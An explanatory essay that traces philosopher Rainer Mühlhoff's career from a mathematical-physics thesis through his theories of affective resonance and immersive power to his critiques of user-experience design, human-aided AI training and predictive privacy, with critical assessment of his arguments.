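# Rainer Mühlhoff's path from the philosophy of affect to the ethics of AI

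## How did Rainer Mühlhoff come from mathematics to philosophy?

Rainer Mühlhoff (born 1982) is a German philosopher and mathematician who has been professor of the ethics of artificial intelligence at the University of Osnabrück since August 2021. He wrote the thesis for his first degree on quantum fields in curved spacetime, and his second degree included gender studies. He then wrote a doctorate on how people affect one another and how power makes use of this, and turned to AI only afterwards.

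### A thesis on particles and gravity

Mühlhoff studied mathematics in Heidelberg, Münster and Leipzig, with minors in theoretical physics and computer science. He took the Diplom, a German degree then roughly equivalent to a master's. The title page of his Leipzig thesis, *Higher Spin Fields on Curved Spacetimes*, is dated December 2007, but the CV on his website gives 2008, probably the year he finished the degree. His supervisor, Rainer Verch, was at the university's Institute for Theoretical Physics. Mühlhoff also spent some time at the University of York, where Christopher Fewster supported the work.

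Particles have a property called spin, a built-in angular momentum that comes only in multiples of one half. The electron has spin ½, and the Dirac equation describes it. In 1982 the physicist Hans Buchdahl proposed a pair of equations meant to describe massive particles of any spin in a spacetime curved by gravity. A physical theory also needs a guarantee that the state of the field at one moment determines exactly one state at every other moment. Mathematicians call the task of proving this the Cauchy problem.

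Wünsch had solved the problem for Buchdahl's equations in 1985, but only in a limited region around the starting point. Mühlhoff solved it for the whole of spacetime, under a standard assumption that, among other things, rules out travel into one's own past. For particles of spin 1 and above, he proved that a solution exists if and only if the starting data satisfy an extra equation.

Buchdahl's equations contain only first derivatives, whereas the strongest available theorems, by Christian Bär, Nicolas Ginoux and Frank Pfäffle, covered second-order equations that behave like the wave equation. To apply these theorems to a first-order operator P, he looked for another first-order operator Q such that applying Q and then P gives an operator of the wave type. The theorems then supply an operator G that turns any localised disturbance into the response of the field, with PQG = 1. Since this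 means P(QG) = 1, QG does for P what G does for PQ. The influence of the disturbance still stays within its causal future or past, because Q only differentiates and so cannot create an effect where there was none.

He wrote in the preface that one part of the thesis remained unfinished. To turn Buchdahl's fields into quantum fields, he needed a suitable inner product, a way of measuring how much two solutions overlap. He found a promising candidate, but constructing it requires choosing a moment in time, and he could not show that the choice makes no difference. A second approach from the literature suited the problem badly.

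The thesis led to a paper, *Cauchy Problem and Green's Functions for First Order Differential Operators* (Mühlhoff 2010), which the *Journal of Mathematical Physics* published in 2011. The paper drops the restriction to Buchdahl's equations and to four dimensions, and proves the general result for every first-order operator that has a partner of the kind just described. Mühlhoff announced a follow-up on Buchdahl's equations and other equations for higher spin. *Linear hyperbolic PDEs with non-commutative time* (2013), a work of mathematical physics, lists the paper among its references.

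Neither the thesis nor the paper has anything to do with computers or society. His criticism of AI does not stem from this work, except in the general sense that he can read the mathematics of machine learning without help.

### The second degree

Mühlhoff moved from mathematics to philosophy gradually. In the preprint of his paper, dated January 2010, he gave his address as the Berlin Mathematical School, a graduate school, at the Technische Universität. He also took his second degree in Berlin, in philosophy, gender studies and German literature. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, published a short biography, *Rainer Mühlhoff*, for its 2023 congress. According to the biography, he worked in quantum physics in an "earlier life" and came to the "critical humanities" through his second degree, but it doesn't explain why he changed fields.

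Mühlhoff has also worked outside universities, as a programmer and as a management consultant. His CV gives no dates or employers for either job, so it is unclear where they fit in his move from mathematics to philosophy. The consulting is the more interesting job here, because his dissertation contains long case studies of teamwork and of life at Google. He has also kept a small habit from mathematics. For more than twenty years he has specialised in typesetting with TeX, the program most mathematicians use to write their papers, and he typeset his own dissertation when it became a book.

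### The doctorate and its supervisors

Mühlhoff received his doctorate in philosophy from the Freie Universität Berlin in 2016. The Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, Germany's national scholarship foundation, funded the dissertation. It was dated March 2016 and originally titled *Immersive Macht. Das Subjekt im Affektgeschehen. Sozialtheorie nach Foucault und Spinoza* (roughly, "Immersive Power. The Subject in the Play of Affect. Social Theory after Foucault and Spinoza"). The printed version, *Immersive Macht* (2018), is 500 pages long and is subtitled "Affect Theory after Spinoza and Foucault". The new subtitle replaces social theory with affect theory and names Spinoza first, which fits the order of the book. It begins with a long reading of Spinoza and reaches Foucault only in its third part.

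His supervisors were Jan Slaby and Martin Saar. Slaby was then junior professor for the philosophy of mind and of the emotions at the Freie Universität. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Jan Slaby*, he received his doctorate in Osnabrück in 2006 for a study of how human feelings relate people to the world. He then helped develop "critical neuroscience", which examines brain research in its social and cultural setting. Over time his interest in emotion became more political. He describes his project in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Jan Slaby* as a "political philosophy of mind", about how power relations in society form and deform the mind. In the year of Mühlhoff's doctorate, Slaby published an article with the subtitle "Situated Affectivity and the Corporate Life Hack", so the two were working on closely related problems.

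Saar's part is visible mainly in the footnotes. Mühlhoff (2018) cites a 2013 work by Saar when he argues in *Immersive Macht* that Spinoza's concept of power has a political purpose. He also cites Saar's writings on the line from Nietzsche to Foucault when he discusses genealogy, the method of criticising a present arrangement by telling how it came about. Saar had thus already written on both Spinoza and Foucault, the philosophers in the dissertation's title.

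Mühlhoff returns to physics in one part of the book, the only place where his first education clearly informs his philosophy. Before developing "resonance" as a philosophical concept, he spends part of a chapter on oscillation and resonance in classical mechanics, using the orbits of Jupiter's moons as an example.

### Affect, power and critique

Mühlhoff uses four ideas from his Berlin years throughout his later work, and each means something slightly different from what its name suggests.

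The seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza used "affect" for the ways in which beings move and are moved by one another, a wider meaning than the everyday one of a feeling inside one person. On Mühlhoff's reading, people become the individuals they are by affecting each other, rather than existing as finished individuals first. His simplest example is someone who is stopped by the police for a check, or meets with sexist behaviour at work, and cannot speak or think clearly, then thinks of a good reply an hour later. On the relational account, the situation itself helps shape what anyone in it can think and say, so the difficulty is not just a matter of the person's nerves.

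The French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984) also saw power as a relation rather than a possession. In his view, it operates in schools, clinics and families as well as in governments, and it both forbids things and shapes people. A school that trains children to sit still and compare their marks, for example, produces people who go on comparing long after they leave. Foucault called this subjectivation, the process by which people become who they are through relations of power. The word plays on two senses of "subject", someone who is subject to a rule and someone who acts.

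Governmentality is Foucault's term for governing people by getting them to govern themselves. An employer who abolishes fixed hours, sets a target and leaves the staff to organise their own days still has control, but the staff now do much of the controlling themselves. This strand of Foucault's work matters most to *Immersive Macht*, in which Mühlhoff asks what happens when such government works through affect.

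Critical theory began in the 1930s as the programme of the Frankfurt School, a circle of German social philosophers around Max Horkheimer. They wanted a theory that would not only describe society, as traditional theory did, but also uncover domination in it and help people to free themselves. Many writers, Mühlhoff among them, now use the term more loosely to include Foucault and much feminist thought. He places his idea of the subject in a tradition that runs from Nietzsche through Freud, Althusser and Foucault to Judith Butler, and his research group in Osnabrück has the plural "Critical Theories" in its name. He also sets himself the demanding standard of not writing as if he stood outside, because the people whom power has shaped are the object of his criticism, its readers and the only ones who could put it into practice.

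### Two research posts in Berlin

Mühlhoff started working at the Freie Universität before he finished his dissertation. From 2015 to 2019 he was part of the Collaborative Research Centre "Affective Societies", one of the large, long-running research networks that the German Research Foundation (DFG) funds. He lists this job among the postdoctoral posts in his CV, although only the years after 2016 were postdoctoral. Freie Universität Berlin's page for former staff, *Dr. Rainer Mühlhoff*, uses the more neutral title "research associate".

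The centre brings together the social sciences and the humanities. According to DFG's *SFB 1171*, its researchers study affect and emotion as crucial factors in how people live together in the twenty-first century, and have tried to build an empirically based theory of affect as a relation. Their work rests on a political claim, stated in Freie Universität Berlin's *Affective Societies*, that affect and emotion help decide whether a society holds together or falls apart. Mühlhoff belonged to the philosophical subproject, B05, which studied changing "repertoires of emotion". Slaby, his supervisor, led it from 2015. The book version of Mühlhoff's dissertation came out of this subproject, and he and Slaby later wrote and edited several works together.

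In October 2019 Mühlhoff moved across Berlin to a postdoctoral post at the Technische Universität, in a new research cluster, "Science of Intelligence" (SCIoI). The cluster does basic research on how intelligence works (the "analytic" side) and how to build it (the "synthetic" side). Mühlhoff announced in *Wechsel an die TU Berlin* that he would work there on the ethics of AI and robotics. SCIoI's *Rainer Mühlhoff* lists him under Project 19, on ethics in the design of such systems.

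The central problem for that project was the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is too entrenched to change easily. Prediction is especially hard for basic research, because most applications lie far in the future. According to SCIoI's *Ethics of intelligence*, the project responded by studying what the researchers themselves imagined their work would lead to. In group discussions, the researchers accepted responsibility for their immediate work but were much vaguer about what others might later do with it.

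The three publications that SCIoI lists under Mühlhoff's name instead address the second half of the dilemma. They deal with data analysis and automated decisions, which companies and public authorities were already using.

Mühlhoff continued to work on affect after he took up AI. In *News and Dates*, he lists a talk on AI to computer scientists at the Freie Universität before the move, and a keynote lecture in Erfurt on resonance, affect and power some months after it. He has remained an associate member of "Affective Societies". In August 2021 he took up the professorship in Osnabrück, at the Institute of Cognitive Science, where Slaby had worked from 2001 to 2008.

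## What does his early work say about affect and power?

Two people in conversation soon fall into a shared rhythm, picking up each other's tone, gestures and way of laughing, usually without noticing. In *Affective resonance and social interaction* (2014, in print 2015), Mühlhoff calls this affective resonance, an interaction in which each party moves the other and is moved in turn, producing an experience that neither brought to it. One of his examples is a wild dance party, where the excited crowd carries each dancer along, each dancer helps to carry the crowd, and people do and feel things they would never have come up with alone.

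### Resonance instead of coordination

Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo had proposed in 2007 that people make sense of the world together, through interaction. They described interaction with the mathematics of dynamical systems, which represents a system's state as a set of numbers and uses an equation to describe how that state changes. When two systems influence each other, their behaviour can become coordinated, meaning that it is correlated, and not by accident. Two pendulum clocks on the same wall, for instance, synchronise because each slightly shakes the wall. According to De Jaegher and Di Paolo, coordination between people affects whether their encounter continues, and the encounter affects how likely they are to coordinate.

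Mühlhoff agrees with them that an interaction is more than the sum of what each person does. But he objects that a correlation is visible only to an observer who compares both systems from outside. A dancer feels a pull rather than observing that her movements match her neighbours'. Although this pull is the first thing she notices, the theory can treat it only as a side effect, a constraint that the overall pattern places on its parts. He also objects that the theory treats physical processes as basic and derives social ones from them.

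The psychologist Daniel Stern came closer to what Mühlhoff wanted. In 1985 Stern described how parents and babies match the rhythm and intensity of each other's sounds and movements, and called this "affect attunement". An experiment by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen from the same year shows how much attunement depends on a live exchange. Babies could attune to a caregiver in another room over a two-way video link. When the researchers instead played a recording from earlier in the same session, the babies became distressed.

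Stern nevertheless explained attunement as the sharing of inner feelings that parent and baby already have. Mühlhoff argues instead that the exchange produces the feeling, and that a person with a private inner life develops only gradually, out of years of such exchanges. The video experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that babies need someone to respond to them, which Stern could accept without giving up his account of inner feelings.

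### What the physics explains

The word "resonance" comes from physics, where it describes how a small force can have a large effect, but only if it suits the thing it acts on. For example, small pushes in the right rhythm make a child on a swing go higher and higher, while pushes in the wrong rhythm achieve little.

The swing is a rather one-sided example, because the child hardly changes the rhythm of the person pushing. Influence runs both ways among Jupiter's moons. While Ganymede orbits the planet once, Europa orbits twice and Io four times. Calculating the three orbits separately gives slightly different figures, and only a calculation that includes the moons' pull on one another gives the exact ratio. The shared pattern also helps protect the orbits against small disturbances. Mühlhoff's other two-way example, the acoustic guitar, is less convincing. He writes that the string sounds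 for longer because the body feeds vibrations back into it, but a hollow body generally makes a note louder and shorter because it draws energy from the string.

The comparison helps to explain why someone can be lively with one stranger and dull with another. It also shows that people in resonance need not behave alike, just as the moons have different orbits. Mühlhoff even counts hostile exchanges, in which each person's reaction drives the other further away, as resonance. The concept is broad enough to cover most encounters in which people react to each other, so it needs much more detail before it can explain any one of them.

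Mühlhoff makes clear that the comparison with physics ends here. Astronomers can compare a moon's actual orbit with the one it would have alone, but there is no scale for measuring how two people's laughter together differs from the way each laughs alone, and their shared laughter is not an average of the two. He also replaces the fixed range of possible states that every dynamical model needs with a distinction between the possible and the "virtual", taken from the French philosophers Henri Bergson and Gilles Deleuze. A possibility is something that people can already picture but that doesn't exist yet. The virtual is a force that makes its own path, as evolution does when it produces a species that nobody could have pictured beforehand.

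This argument is somewhat strained because the model that predicts the moons' orbits is a dynamical system, with states, equations and an outside observer, which is the kind of model he rejects for people. The example shows that things which influence each other can behave as one system, but it does not support his further conclusion that relations come before individuals. For that he relies on Deleuze and on what it feels like to be in a crowd.

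Mühlhoff still accepts that individuals differ. Each has a "potential to resonate", a readiness to be moved in certain ways. Past relations form this readiness, and it shapes the next encounter. Because some of those relations were unequal, such as those between men and women, he ended the paper with a plan to extend the theory to gender roles and other forms of power.

### From resonance to immersive power

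Mühlhoff carried out this plan in *Immersive Macht*, which has four parts. The first grounds resonance in Spinoza, for whom a being's power includes both its capacity to affect others and its capacity to be affected. Someone who is easily moved has a kind of power, but she also gives others a way to influence her. Mühlhoff presents this starting point as a strategic choice against Western individualism and concedes that his combination of Spinoza and Foucault is open to dispute.

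In the second part, Mühlhoff applies the idea of resonance to a family with fixed gender roles, psychoanalysts and their patients, crowds, and parents with infants. His main point is that a relation can be mutual without being equal. One partner may grow steadily more dominant and the other more accommodating, each encouraging the other. He argues that exploitation can also work this way.

In the third part he turns to norms, using Foucault and the American philosopher Judith Butler. Butler holds that people perform their gender by repeating gestures and ways of speaking that count as male or female. Mühlhoff adds that by the time a gesture is recognisable as feminine, many small reactions from other people have already steered the person making it towards it. He still thinks language and institutions help make people who they are, but no longer treats them as the full explanation.

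The fourth part is about immersive power, which draws people into a stimulating social setting so that they feel its demands as their own wishes. For Mühlhoff, power is immersive only if the setting favours just a few ways of interacting and people are so deeply involved that they become less capable of others. A lively party normally doesn't qualify, because it absorbs its guests for an evening but leaves the rest of their habits intact. In his view, immersive power is partly replacing an older kind that worked through role models, guilt and a bad conscience. He sees it mainly in the creative middle classes of Western countries, and names filter bubbles and personalised marketing among the developments that spread it beyond work.

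### The office that should not feel like work

Mühlhoff opens the book with a scene from Carmen Losmann's documentary *Work Hard Play Hard* (2011), about a new office building for the consumer goods company Unilever in Hamburg. An architect reads out the brief for bright, transparent offices that make work fun. He remarks that clients very rarely describe the feelings they want a building to produce. He says the place should on no account remind him of working. The planners want the kind of furniture people have in their living rooms and kitchens.

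The reasons are economic. Employees can now take their files and computers anywhere, so they come to the office mainly to meet each other. Unilever constantly needs new products, and according to the film 80 per cent of innovations arise from unplanned communication. The architects therefore try to create as many chance meetings as they can.

Nobody orders the staff to be sociable or inventive. They talk in the kitchen because they enjoy it, and the company gets the ideas. Mühlhoff regards this as a new form of what Foucault called governmentality. The example makes his concept easy to grasp, but it is evidence only of what a client and its architects intended. It doesn't show whether people in the finished building forgot they were working, or worked longer as a result.

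*Immersion at Work* (2018), by Mühlhoff and Slaby, covers employees themselves in more detail, through two workplace studies, one on teamwork and one on "Life at Google". Their example of teamwork is Claire, a 33-year-old marketing professional in Brisbane whom the researcher Melissa Gregg interviewed twice within a year. Claire had chosen to work from Monday to Wednesday to look after her child. She still dealt with emails on Thursday mornings, and over the year her unpaid work spread to the evenings and most of the weekend. Her managers had not asked for this. She told Gregg that she did it for her own sanity, that colleagues couldn't be expected to remember her days off, and that she was thankful for such an unusual arrangement.

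Mühlhoff and Slaby call the combination of team, laptop, sofa, partner and habits an "affective arrangement". Within it, Claire's gratitude, her guilt at being the exception and her wish for appreciation get her to do extra work that a manager's order might not. A simpler explanation is that she had more work than fits into three days. She said that without the extra work she would wake at four in the morning thinking about her tasks. Both explanations may be true, because overload alone doesn't explain why she felt grateful to the company.

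The material on Google is thinner, consisting mainly of the company's careers website, academic writing on the technology industry and a 2006 blog post by the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz. At that time Google offered its engineers toys, billiard tables, free food, a laundry service and a bus to work. A model spaceship hung in the main building and a dinosaur skeleton stood outside. Mühlhoff and Slaby argue that the company was cultivating its engineers' love of play, because play leads to ideas that no manager can order. Swartz claimed that Google made adults childish, and that even those who wanted to leave were afraid they couldn't survive anywhere else.

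Swartz was describing people he knew, and Mühlhoff and Slaby leave open how accurate he was about Google. Yet they need something like his claim, because they hold that such settings change people permanently and so lock them in. Establishing this would take interviews with the same employees over several years, including some after they had left, rather than a recruitment page and a blog post. Mühlhoff says in the book that he chose his examples because they illustrate a point clearly, and he does not present them as representative.

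### Why is immersive power hard to criticise?

Claire had no unfair order to refuse or complain about. According to Mühlhoff and Slaby, people in her position who object to their team's demands go against their image of themselves as good colleagues and put friendships at risk. If they can't keep up, they tend to blame themselves.

An extreme version of this trap comes from the theatre. In *Verunsichern, Vereinnahmen, Verschmelzen* (2017; roughly, "Unsettling, Absorbing, Merging"), Mühlhoff and Theresa Schütz describe a 2014 performance in Copenhagen by the group SIGNA, which Schütz had attended. Visitors spent five hours as patients in an invented psychiatric clinic. They exchanged their clothes for worn uniforms and answered intimate questions in front of others. If a visitor protested that she wasn't ill, the actors treated this as a symptom. The US Army has also used immersion, for training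 at Fort Irwin in California, where it hired 250 Iraqis living in the United States to play villagers. The training was meant to teach soldiers to react in ways that would win people's trust in Iraq.

Mühlhoff and Schütz distinguish immersion from resonance. Friends who laugh together are in resonance, but any of them can change the subject or go home. Immersion happens when a setting singles out one susceptibility, such as a tendency to feel guilty, and strengthens it until the person can no longer respond in other ways. They call this "modulation" and reject the word "manipulation" because it suggests there is something the person would really have thought or done if left alone. They think no such untouched self exists. Claire's sense of duty is her own, even though the team makes use of it.

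This makes criticism harder still, since nobody can tell Claire that her wishes are false. Mühlhoff's solution starts from Foucault, who described critique as the art of not being governed quite so much. Mühlhoff extends this to affect, so that critique means refusing to be affected in a certain way. People first have to work out how they became so easy to affect in that way, which he calls "onto-genealogy". Claire could ask where her readiness to feel guilty comes from, who relied on it in the past and who profits from it now. Mühlhoff thinks people should do this together, and he offers his concepts as tools for it. He and Schütz suggest that theatre can also help, because someone who has felt the pull of a clinic she knew was invented may recognise the same pull at work.

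This is a plausible account of how criticism begins, but it gives no rule for deciding which influences to reject. On Mühlhoff's own premises, everyone is always under some influence, and a close family or a religious order also shapes people's wishes through deep involvement. The people concerned have to decide for themselves, but immersive power impairs their judgement.

### Objections and later uses

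Kerstin Andermann (2018), of Leuphana University of Lüneburg, reviewed the book in the year it came out. She praised it as lively and politically engaged philosophy, and thought its concepts were a particular strength. Her first objection is that Mühlhoff rejects the idea of a fixed human nature but then generalises about human beings from infant and crowd psychology.

Mühlhoff had seen at least part of this problem. In the 2014 paper he cited the psychologist Philip Cushman, who argued that Stern had built a Western idea of the self into his picture of the infant. The book discusses at length the cultural setting of Stern's theory, including its image of the mother. Mühlhoff argues that in the middle of the twentieth century the Western middle classes still saw a small child as dependent on and subordinate to its parents, but that from about the 1980s they increasingly saw it as a partner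 in an exchange. In his view, children raised this way grew into adults whom a stimulating team can easily draw in. He concludes that resonance matters so much today because of this particular history.

This answers only part of the objection. It doesn't address the crowd psychology, and it fits poorly with the paper's claim that newborn babies relate to others through resonance. Mühlhoff could reply that the capacity is universal and only its social importance is recent. His argument would then depend mostly on the link between the nursery and the open-plan office, and to support that link he would need to compare adults who were brought up differently.

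Andermann also finds it unclear how immersive power acts on people as both bodies and minds. She wanted more on Spinoza's doctrine that body and mind are one thing under two descriptions, so that neither acts on the other. Mühlhoff and Slaby use this doctrine to justify studying whole situations instead of asking how outside influences get into an inner mind. That explains why they don't look for a mechanism, but it explains little about what happens in Claire at four in the morning. Mühlhoff and Schütz come closer to an answer when they describe feedback in which a setting strengthens a susceptibility and makes it hard to escape.

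Mühlhoff later applied these ideas to authoritarianism in *Macht, Autorität, Bewunderung* (2020). He describes an "affective disposition" as a readiness to affect others and be affected that may lie dormant until a situation brings it out. One of his examples is the oral examination, where telling a student to her face that she has earned a mediocre mark takes a capacity for judging people that not everyone has. He finds authoritarian dispositions in calls for law and order and in admiration for the founders of technology companies.

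In the same essay, Mühlhoff takes a harsher view of immersion than he had three years earlier, when he and Schütz called it a comparatively non-violent way of controlling behaviour. He classes the absorption of employees in immersive workplaces as a form of violence and describes it as "manipulative", a word he and Schütz had rejected. The category comes from the German writer Jan Philipp Reemtsma, who uses it for violence that takes hold of another person's body for its own purposes. Calling immersion violent gives critics a firm basis for objecting to it, which they lacked before. But Mühlhoff admits that most people in start-ups don't experience it as violence, so he still has to explain why anyone should trust his description over theirs.

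## How did he move from affect to data and AI?

Mühlhoff brought concepts he already had to his work on digital technology. The introduction to *Immersive Macht* mentions filter bubbles and big data, and in 2019 Mühlhoff, Anja Breljak and Slaby devoted a whole volume, *Affekt Macht Netz* ("Affect Power Net"), to digital society. Breljak, a doctoral researcher on affect and media, wrote the introduction with him. It opens with the yellow vests, the French protest movement of late 2018, whose leaders included the administrators of large Facebook groups. Breljak and Mühlhoff argue that platforms not only spread a movement's messages but also help produce its moods and leaders, through features such as live video with instant comments. Mühlhoff's own chapter, *Big Data is Watching You*, examines how Facebook and Google collect usage data under cover of "informed consent".

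### Devices that keep their users ignorant

Many people believe that they can't understand their phone or computer, and have stopped wanting to. Mühlhoff argues in *Digitale Entmündigung und User Experience Design* (2018) that the design of these devices helps produce this attitude. User experience design shapes everything people perceive and feel when they use a product. "Entmündigung" was long the German legal term for taking away an adult's right to manage her own affairs. Mühlhoff chose the word in reference to Kant, who defined enlightenment as leaving behind "Unmündigkeit", the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. Kant blamed this inability largely on a lack of courage, but Mühlhoff uses "Entmündigung" to shift the blame to the circumstances that make people dependent.

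One of these circumstances is the nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein popularized the term in 2008 for small changes in how a choice is presented, such as putting the healthy food in a cafeteria at eye level. Nobody loses an option, but more people pick the one the designer prefers. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to benefit the people choosing. Mühlhoff replies that the technique works just as well for the designer's profit. In 2012, for instance, Facebook redesigned the window that asked users to let an outside company's game see their data. The old window had two equal buttons, to allow or refuse this. The new one had a single button, "Play Game", with the details about the data below it, where most users don't look.

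Designers used to test such changes by watching five to fifteen paid participants try out a website. Now they can show two versions to different groups of the site's real visitors and count which group more often does what the company wants. The visitors don't know they are taking part in this "A/B test". Designers also use tracking services to follow visitors from click to click. According to figures Mühlhoff cites, 56 per cent of the ten million most important websites used Google's free service in 2018. He calls the service a "social hack", a term he had already discussed in *Immersive Macht*. Web designers who only want a better site install Google's code and thereby help Google follow people across much of the internet.

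Mühlhoff's own addition is the "sealed surface", a design that hides how a device works. His best example is the foot switch on a vacuum cleaner. Older switches show a nozzle with or without bristles, and users have to work out which suits their floor. Newer ones show a tile or a carpet, so users choose a floor and learn nothing about the nozzle. A microwave with buttons for fish, pasta and popcorn likewise hides that it has only two settings, power and time. The change took longer on computers. In the early 1990s, the Windows File Manager displayed drives and folders as the machine stored them. Later programs let people explore and then search, and a smartphone offers a short list of whatever is probably relevant at that moment. Mühlhoff suspects that people would have objected to phones that copy all their data to a company's server if they had not already lost any sense of where their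 data were.

All this is subjectivation in Foucault's sense. Designers assume that users neither can nor want to understand their products, and people who live with these products gradually become such users. Mühlhoff doesn't think anyone planned the whole development, although some companies knowingly profit from it. He accepts that many people couldn't use computers without simple interfaces, but he objects to designs that keep people from understanding the technology when they want to. He suggests that a menu of "advanced" settings would often be enough.

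Mühlhoff's examples are good, but the history behind them is less certain. He states without figures that the public understands its devices less well than it used to. Far fewer people used computers in the days of File Manager, however, and many of them had to learn how the machines worked. If the average user knows less today, this may simply be because many more people use computers. His account of a Gmail window has a similar gap. The window asks for the user's phone number and hides the way to decline behind a small link labelled "click here". Mühlhoff says that a plain "not now" button would clearly reduce the number of people who comply. He is probably right, but only Google can run the A/B test to check, which lends some support to his complaint about unequal access to knowledge.

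### How a click becomes training data

Designers can use people's clicks to learn which button works, and the same clicks can also help train a machine. In *Human-aided artificial intelligence*, which came out in print in 2020, Mühlhoff (2019) uses this to explain why deep learning had become so successful, adding to the usual explanation of faster chips. He says the most profitable systems of the time learned from examples that people had already labelled with the right answer, such as a photograph labelled "dog". Training adjusts the system's internal numbers until it also gives the right answer for new photographs. Leading face recognition systems needed more than 200 million pictures, so companies had to find a great many people to label them, preferably without pay.

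The computer scientist Luis von Ahn had found a way to do this before deep learning took off. He noted that people had spent nine billion hours playing solitaire in 2003, and wanted to put such time to use. In his "ESP game", two strangers saw the same picture and scored points when they typed the same word. Since they couldn't communicate, a word they both typed was usually a good description. Within four months, players produced about 1.3 million labels for some 290,000 pictures.

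Luis von Ahn's best-known invention is reCAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle, such as a distorted word to type, that a website uses to keep out automated programs. The early reCAPTCHA showed two words, only one of which the computer already knew. The known word was used to check that the visitor was human, and when enough visitors agreed on the other, the computer had a reliable reading of it. Google bought the company, and visitors' answers became training data for industrial deep learning. Visitors solve CAPTCHAs only because they can't reach the page otherwise.

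A search engine gets its answers even less conspicuously. When someone opens the second result, comes straight back and opens the fifth, Google records both clicks and the return. Together, these suggest that the fifth result suited the query better. With many such records, the company can adjust the ranking. This training never finishes, because new pages and new interests keep appearing.

Mühlhoff looks closely at what gets people to take part, because he sees each motive as a different relation of power. Players take part for fun, and people who search the web do so because they can hardly do without a search engine. Facebook's users named the friends in their photographs to be sociable, while drivers let insurers track them in return for a discount. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk earn a few cents for each task of a few seconds, and a programmer can call on them with a line of code,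 as if they were part of the software. Many of these workers live in poorer countries, as do many of the people who check violent and sexual posts for social media companies. Some of the people who check posts suffer lasting psychological damage.

He concludes that commercial AI "captures" human intelligence and no longer simulates it. A chess program simulates a human skill inside a machine. Google Search, as he describes it, is a network of machines and people, and its intelligence belongs to the whole network. The network also influences its users, because they rely on it for what they know. He describes the change as one from simulation to the "immersion" of human skills, a term that recalls his earlier work.

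The description fits search well but face recognition less well, because a trained system can identify a face in a new photograph without anyone's help. Mühlhoff points out that such systems need constant correction, which Facebook got from 2017 by asking users whether it had recognised them correctly. This shows that people keep the system accurate, but not that they take part each time it recognises a face.

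Mühlhoff was describing the deep learning of the 2010s, and his main observation still holds in 2026. Large language models first learn from an immense amount of text that people wrote, mostly for one another. Companies then pay people to write and rate answers. Search engines and social media still adapt to clicks.

The limits Mühlhoff saw in deep learning have not lasted. He took them from a 2017 talk by Andrew Ng, who had led AI departments at Google and Baidu. Ng said that AI could soon automate whatever a person does with about one second of thought, and that progress usually slows once a system reaches human level. Mühlhoff inferred that the potential of deep learning was "inherently tied" to human cognitive skills. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a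 computer can check, such as mathematical proofs, so part of the training no longer depends on human answers. Companies now compete for chips and electricity, whereas Ng thought training data were the one scarce resource. The contrast between capturing and simulating has also weakened, because chatbot makers collected human writing to build machines that converse like a person.

### A health condition that nobody disclosed

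Around 2020 Mühlhoff's main question changed from how companies obtain data to what they can do with it. In 2020 he published "Automatisierte Ungleichheit" ("Automated Inequality"), an essay on the ethics of AI in what he calls the "biopolitical turn" of digital capitalism. Biopolitics is Foucault's term for power over whole populations, for instance through public health. Mühlhoff later cited the essay for the point that operators of predictive systems want to manage entire populations rather than particular people.

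He developed the concept of predictive privacy for this. He defined it fully in *Predictive privacy* (2021) and called for the law to protect it in *Predictive privacy* (2023). Both articles mention a University of Pennsylvania study, which found that a model can predict from people's Facebook posts whether they have conditions such as depression or diabetes. The 2023 article also gives the hypothetical example of an employer who refuses someone a job because of a predicted tendency to depression.

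To build such a model, a company needs data on what many people post and whether they have had depression. These people may have given their data willingly, and the company may have removed their names. Training finds patterns in the posts that are more common among those who have been depressed. The company then enters a job applicant's posts. In Mühlhoff's notation, the model is a function P_W, which turns her data D into an estimate A = P_W(D). W stands for the training data, all of which came from other people. The employer now has an estimate of the applicant's health, although she never disclosed anything about it and nobody stole anything from her.

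Under the 2021 definition, this violates her predictive privacy if it happens against her will or without her knowledge and leads to a decision that affects someone's well-being or freedom. The prediction can be wrong, so that she loses the job by mistake, or right, so that she loses it because of a depression she had kept to herself. A more accurate model would reject fewer healthy people by mistake, but it would also expose more people who wanted to keep an illness private. Mühlhoff finds Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt's proposed "right to reasonable inferences" too weak because it would protect people only from unjustified conclusions about them.

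He also sees a wrong in how the employer decides. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people in the training data who post as she does have had depression. That figure describes those people, but the employer needs a yes or no about her, so it assumes the more likely answer and treats her as if it were true. Mühlhoff calls this step "crossing the prediction gap" and considers it a violation of human dignity. Such mistakes are also hard to correct, because an employer soon notices a bad hire but never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have worked.

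In 2021 he called it generally wrong to treat people on the basis of predictions, even reasonable ones. His definition of a predictive privacy violation is narrower than this statement. It doesn't count against a doctor who offers a smoker a lung scan, since the smoker can know about the prediction and agree to it. He also accepts that society has to weigh predictive privacy against beneficial uses of prediction. Bank advisers and personnel managers have always guessed at people's futures, but Mühlhoff argues that a model can do this to millions of people at once, at almost no extra cost, and that this gives its owner a new kind of power over society.

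### Why does he want collective protection?

Luciano Floridi and other philosophers had already proposed "group privacy", which gives rights to the groups that algorithms sort people into. An algorithm might put the applicant in a group of people who post late at night and use certain words. Discrimination law doesn't recognise such a group, and its members don't know that they belong to it. Mühlhoff objects that a model can compare the applicant with everyone in the training data without forming groups, and that she deserves protection even if nobody else suffers. He focuses on a different group, the people who supplied the training data, and argues that they have a duty to make sure their data do not enable others to do harm.

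This duty conflicts with the usual idea that people may decide for themselves what to disclose. If only a small percentage of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, the company still has several million examples from which to predict everyone else's. This minority determines what the company can work out about all its users, so anyone who clicks "agree" is also deciding for other people. Mühlhoff therefore doubts that individual consent can justify training such a model.

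Anonymity doesn't help the applicant either. Much privacy research tries to prevent a repeat of a case from the 1990s, when Massachusetts released the hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their dependants without names, and the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the governor's. One modern defence is differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much anyone can learn about a single person in a data set. It protects the people whose data trained the model, but the applicant isn't one of them. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff calls differential and predictive privacy "antagonists". He suspects that the industry promotes differential privacy to keep discriminatory business models viable. His technical point is sound whether or not he is right about the motive.

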